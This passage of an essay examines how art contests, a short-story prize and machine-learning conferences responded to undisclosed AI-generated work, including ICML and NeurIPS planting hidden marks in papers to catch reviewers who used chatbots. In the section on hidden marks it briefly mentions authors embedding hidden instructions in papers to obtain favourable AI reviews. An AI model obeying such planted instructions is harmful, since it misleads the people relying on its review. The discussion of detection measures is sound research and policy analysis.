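In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray did the opposite and entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. It showed a flamingo in Aruba scratching its belly, with its neck bent so that it looked headless. The jury gave it third place and the public voted it their favourite. Astray then told the organisers that it was a real photograph, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won*.

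The organisers disqualified the picture and gave third place to another entry. Lily Fierman, whose company runs the contest, called Astray's message "important, relevant and timely" but said she didn't want to stop other artists from winning in the AI category. She and her colleagues had debated the decision and put fairness first, according to My Modern Met's *Winner of AI Photo Contest Disqualified*. They also planned to publish a discussion with Astray.

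This considerate response undid most of the harm to the next entrant in line. Smithsonian magazine mentions no change to the contest's rules. The rules had no obvious gap, because an AI category already implies that the entries are AI images. The organisers could have started asking finalists for their prompts and earlier versions, as a photography contest can ask for a camera file.

Astray (2024) wrote in Fortune that a win would prove human-made work had not lost its relevance. One third place can't prove that, particularly since the jurors thought a machine had made the image. It is better evidence that experts who expect AI images can mistake a strange photograph for one. Astray admitted some reservations about lying to the judges but hoped the message would outweigh them.

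### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 readers alleged that Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, had used AI in "The Serpent in the Grove", which had won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for the Caribbean region. This was a harder problem for the prize because Nazir had made no such announcement. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes a huge debate over whether he had written the story. The dispute started after the detector Pangram reportedly flagged it, according to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta’s partnership with Commonwealth short story*. Scroll.in reported that critics also cited high detector scores for two of the other four regional winners.

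The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first accepted its writers' word. In a statement of 19 May, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, the foundation's director-general, Farook (2026), said that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI. The foundation didn't use AI detectors because the stories were unpublished, and putting them through such software raised questions of consent and ownership. She said the prize had to work on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed.

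The foundation then spent a month reviewing the five winning stories. Its staff interviewed the writers and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped files. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that none of the writers had used AI to write their stories. Eight days later, the foundation named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries.

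Drafts are better evidence than a detector score alone, because they can show how a story developed and the writer can answer questions about them. Outsiders still can't check the foundation's evidence, since the statement lists the kinds of evidence but doesn't reproduce any. Granta, the magazine that had published the winning stories for more than a decade, ended its partnership with the prize.

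The allegation prompted a bigger procedural review than the Allen, Eldagsen or Astray cases had. The Commonwealth Foundation says on its *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page that it has postponed the opening of the 2027 prize until January to review its processes, entry rules and submission guidelines. It hasn't yet announced what will change. The case shows that an institution can start a serious reform even though nobody deliberately deceived it and its own inquiry found no AI use.

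A covert demonstration would have been kinder in one way, because the demonstrator admits to the entry and no innocent writer is suspected over it. But after one confirmed AI winner, readers would probably have become more suspicious of the next unknown writer too. The foundation said that many of its finalists are at the start of their careers and had never faced this kind of attention.

### Undisclosed AI use at conferences and journals

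The big machine-learning venues have changed far more than the contests, mostly for publicly stated reasons. In late 2025, people complained that authors and reviewers at ICLR 2026 were submitting AI-written text. ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. Staff could use detection software to help choose which papers to examine, but would act only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

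Outside analysis had already shown the scale of the problem. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and 9% of the 19,490 papers as more than half AI text. The same test classed nearly all the reviews from 2022 as human-written. ICLR thanked the people who had run such analyses and noted that its policy of publishing reviews had made them possible. Pangram's audit covered the whole conference without deceiving anyone, while a covert demonstration tests only the few people who happen to get the paper.

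ICLR's current policy requires authors to disclose AI help with the research but only recommends disclosing help with drafting the paper. It also holds authors responsible for any substantial falsehood the AI produces, and ICLR treats such falsehoods as a breach of its ethics code.

In the final checks for its 2026 meeting, ACL, the leading language-processing conference, found more than 100 accepted papers that cited works that don't exist. Software flagged the references, and senior organisers confirmed each one before rejecting the papers. ACL later decided that the authors would have to go through the normal resubmission process.

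ACL explicitly applied this rule whether a person or an AI had invented the reference. A paper like Zochi's, which ACL had accepted a year earlier, would still pass this check if its references were real. The rule addresses carelessness, so it would stop a lazy cheat much more easily than a company that had checked its AI's work.

Some organisers restrict AI writing itself. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, in which authors argue for a view, accepted only papers written substantially by people. The organisers explained in NeurIPS (2026) that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant. The detector Pangram classed 273 of the track's 971 submissions as entirely AI-written. But when the organisers set it to examine longer stretches of text at a time, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. If a rule relies on a detector, a technical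 setting can therefore greatly change how many papers are rejected.

### Calling the authors

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the volunteer-run journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), began a trial in which he asked authors to talk to him about their own papers. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the trial and the pressure that led to it. TMLR's submissions had tripled in a year, and single-author submissions had risen 13-fold. Its editors rejected about 6% of papers without review in 2023, but by 2026 they were rejecting about 53%.

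Shah informally picked ten papers that were about to be rejected without review and wrote to each paper's authors that an editor would like to talk before sending the paper to reviewers.

| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| Authors withdrew the paper | 1 |
| Author said they were too busy | 1 |
| Author agreed to a call but did not appear | 1 |
| Author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
| Author knew the main ideas but struggled with technical details | 3 |
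| Author answered everything | 1 |

The basic questions included what problem the paper addressed and what its symbols meant. All three papers whose authors failed these questions had a single author. Two of the seven authors who spoke to Shah later emailed answers to questions they had failed on the call, and Pangram classed both emails as entirely AI-written. The author who had answered every question admitted a major error in one of the paper's main conclusions. TMLR rejected all ten papers but let that author resubmit.

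These numbers don't measure how common the problem is at TMLR, because Shah chose only from papers that the editors already thought were bad. He partly wanted to check whether the editors were rejecting the right papers, and the result made the editors more confident that they were. His invitation was slightly misleading, since it implied that the papers were on their way to reviewers. That seems a small fault, because he gave each author a chance to defend a paper that would otherwise have been rejected without one.

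The calls and preparation took 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, or about three hours each, which is as long as many reviews take. At that rate, interviews about every ICLR 2026 submission would have taken around 50,000 to 60,000 hours. Shah and colleagues have designed an automated exam, greCAPTCHA, that questions authors about their papers under supervision. In a test with 31 researchers, it distinguished people's own papers from unfamiliar ones fairly well. But even at its best it could misjudge about one genuine author in five, which is far too many for an exam that could lose someone a publication.

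An interview can show whether a person is able to explain and defend a paper, but it can't show whether an AI wrote it. An engineer at a start-up who had studied a paper by the company's AI might pass easily, so TMLR would still catch few well-prepared covert demonstrations. But it would catch people who submit work they don't understand, which is probably the more common problem.

TMLR introduced other measures that summer. Someone who writes only single-author papers may now submit at most two a year, and the limits double for active reviewers and editors. Every submission gets an AI-written review of whether its evidence supports its claims, alongside the human reviews. Since late August, papers have also had to explain their findings clearly, and the editors expect most papers written entirely by AI to fail this standard for now.

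### Hidden marks in papers

In 2026 the organisers of ICML and NeurIPS deceived some of their reviewers by putting hidden text in papers. The text could expose anyone who copied a chatbot's review.

ICML had asked reviewers beforehand which of two policies they preferred. One banned AI entirely, while the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing reviews. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* explains that authors could also insist on reviewers who used no AI. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy would suit them.

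The organisers used the marks to catch 506 of these reviewers, who had used AI in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person checked every case. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had carried the marks.

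ICML requires each submission to have a nominated reviewer, who reviews other papers in return. If that reviewer broke the ban, ICML rejected the submission, which also affected any co-authors. ICML had warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their papers rejected. According to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference may also give the names of people who break its rules to other conferences and journals that ask.

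Agarwal and colleagues said they were judging only the broken agreement, not the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They regretted the disruption, because some papers needed new reviewers and some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. If half of the 497 rejected papers had three reviews each, reviewers had spent 1,500 to 3,000 hours on papers that the organisers then rejected for an unrelated reason, far more time than any covert demonstration of an AI-made paper has wasted.

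NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because it breaks confidentiality, though they may use AI for background research. The hidden text NeurIPS put in papers caused a problem that ICML's statement doesn't mention. According to The Transmitter, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the text in a paper and thought the authors had added it. His suspicion was reasonable, because some authors have put hidden instructions in papers to get favourable AI reviews. He initially rejected the paper, then changed his mind after finding the same thing in a second paper and reading about it online.

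Auer thinks other papers may have been rejected by reviewers who never found out. The NeurIPS committee said it was replying to everyone who noticed the marks and telling them not to penalise the paper. But a reviewer who assumes the authors are cheating may give a low score without reporting the marks.

Auer also objected to the principle, writing that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found marks in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' version of her own paper. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the visible point of failure, and that traps won't fix peer review's larger problems. Shah, who led the ICML effort, said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of careless AI reviews. He is not a neutral source, and a survey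 of reviewers would be better evidence.

### Whether critics of secret submissions can accept the marks

Anyone who thinks volunteer reviewers should never be deceived must also reject the marks. Most objections to the start-ups' papers were narrower. Ashwinee Panda complained that organisers had no chance to refuse, but ICML's organisers ran the check themselves. Reviewers who complained about doing unpaid work for a company's publicity can also consistently accept the marks, which advertised no product and added no work for reviewers who followed the rules.

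ICML's deception was also narrower than that of a covert AI-made paper, which misleads every reviewer about who did the research. ICML reviewers who simply read the paper were not misled about anything that mattered to the review. The marks work much like a wrong answer that a teacher plants in a leaked answer key, which students who do their own work never copy. The reviewers had also promised not to use AI, so they could expect some kind of check.

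This defence fails in Auer's case. The organisers' secrecy misled him about the authors and nearly deprived them of a fair review, even though he wasn't caught breaking a rule. The authors hadn't agreed to this either. NeurIPS had in effect let its reviewers suspect innocent people of misconduct, which is a more serious wrong than taking a few hours of a reviewer's time.

ICML's results suggest that much of this secrecy is unnecessary. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people knew about the method for almost the whole review period, and it still caught 506 reviewers. NeurIPS said that discussing the marks in detail would make them less effective, which may be true, but a conference could still tell every reviewer and author at the start that papers may contain the organisers' hidden checks. This warning would mean catching fewer people, but reviewers like Auer would know whom to ask.

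The penalties deserve criticism too. A demonstrator who fools a reviewer normally withdraws the paper, and the reviewer stays anonymous, but at ICML a junior researcher could lose a year's work because a senior co-author had pasted a paper they were reviewing into a chatbot. ICML had warned co-authors, and holding the whole team responsible gives them a reason to choose a reliable reviewer, but banning the guilty reviewer instead would be fairer to the others.

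### Which changes came from demonstrations

The table separates the institutions that somebody deliberately tested from those that responded to other people's AI use.

| Change | What came before it | Did a demonstration cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado State Fair requires artists to disclose AI | Allen's win | Yes, if his entry counts as a demonstration |
| Sony awards require a photographic origin | Eldagsen's refusal | Probably |
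| World Press Photo excludes AI-generated images | Photojournalists' protests | At most indirectly |
| Commonwealth prize reviews its rules | An allegation about the winners | No |
| ICLR requires a section on AI use | Widespread AI use by authors and reviewers | Little sign of it |
| TMLR limits submissions and questions authors | A flood of weak papers | No |
| ACL rejects papers with invented references | More than 100 such papers | No |
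| ICML and NeurIPS hide marks in papers | Reviewers' use of AI | No |

ICLR is the most debatable case. The dispute over the papers by Carl and Zochi at its workshops was in March 2025, and the rules for the next conference required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI. The dispute may have influenced those rules, since the chairs almost certainly knew about it. But they based the policy on ICLR's existing ethics code and on errors that AI systems make, and when they tightened enforcement they cited complaints about AI-written papers and reviews. They would very likely have needed such a policy even if the start-ups had submitted nothing.

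Demonstrations seem to have influenced contests more than conferences, partly because the contests had no rule about AI. A single winner was enough to reveal the gap, and a committee could fill it with one sentence. Large conferences usually have rules already and need to know how often people break them, which they can't learn from one accepted paper. Timing probably matters too, since few organisers had thought about AI images when Allen won in 2022. By 2026, nobody needed a stunt to learn that people were submitting AI-made work.

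Institutions can also punish the tester, as Linux developers did when they banned the University of Minnesota. A demonstration can also hasten a change already under way. The University of Reading's exam test strengthened the case for redesigning assessment, but universities had been discussing that since ChatGPT appeared.

News coverage may make demonstrations look more effective than they are, because journalists report on contests that change their rules after a scandal and have little reason to return to those that don't. TechRadar reports that many photography contests have updated their terms since Eldagsen's win. He may have influenced them, but they also had to deal with large numbers of AI images.

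### Tracing a reform to its cause

The most direct evidence that a demonstration led to a new AI rule would be the institution's own records. The case is strong if a committee's minutes show that nobody had proposed a rule before the demonstration and that members cited the demonstration when they adopted one. If a draft rule already existed, the demonstration at most sped up its adoption. A press statement is weaker evidence, since organisers may prefer to say they had already planned the change, or may credit a famous incident because it makes a better story.

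Researchers could also compare contests that were fooled by AI work with similar contests that were not, and count how many in each group adopted an AI rule within a year. If 70% of the fooled contests and 30% of the others did so, a study with about 24 contests in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The contests should match in size, subject and existing rules, and the fooled group has to include contests where the demonstration led to no change.

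Such a comparison would miss some of the effect, because organisers read the news. If Eldagsen's refusal led a hundred other contests to change their rules, the fooled and unfooled groups might look alike even though he had influenced both. Interviews could help if researchers asked organisers what prompted the change before mentioning any demonstration.

A better experiment would use tests that organisers had approved. A body that oversees many contests or workshops could ask which ones would accept a test at some point, test a random half of them first, and compare the changes both halves made over the following year. The organisers in the first half would receive their results privately, so the other half wouldn't learn from them. This would measure how much institutions change after a private failure, though perhaps not after a public scandal.

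Researchers would also need to test whether the new rule works. With the organisers' permission, they could enter AI-made work again after the reform and see whether judges or staff catch more of it than before. They should also record how often organisers ask for original files, because a right to request them, like Nikon's, helps only if organisers use it.
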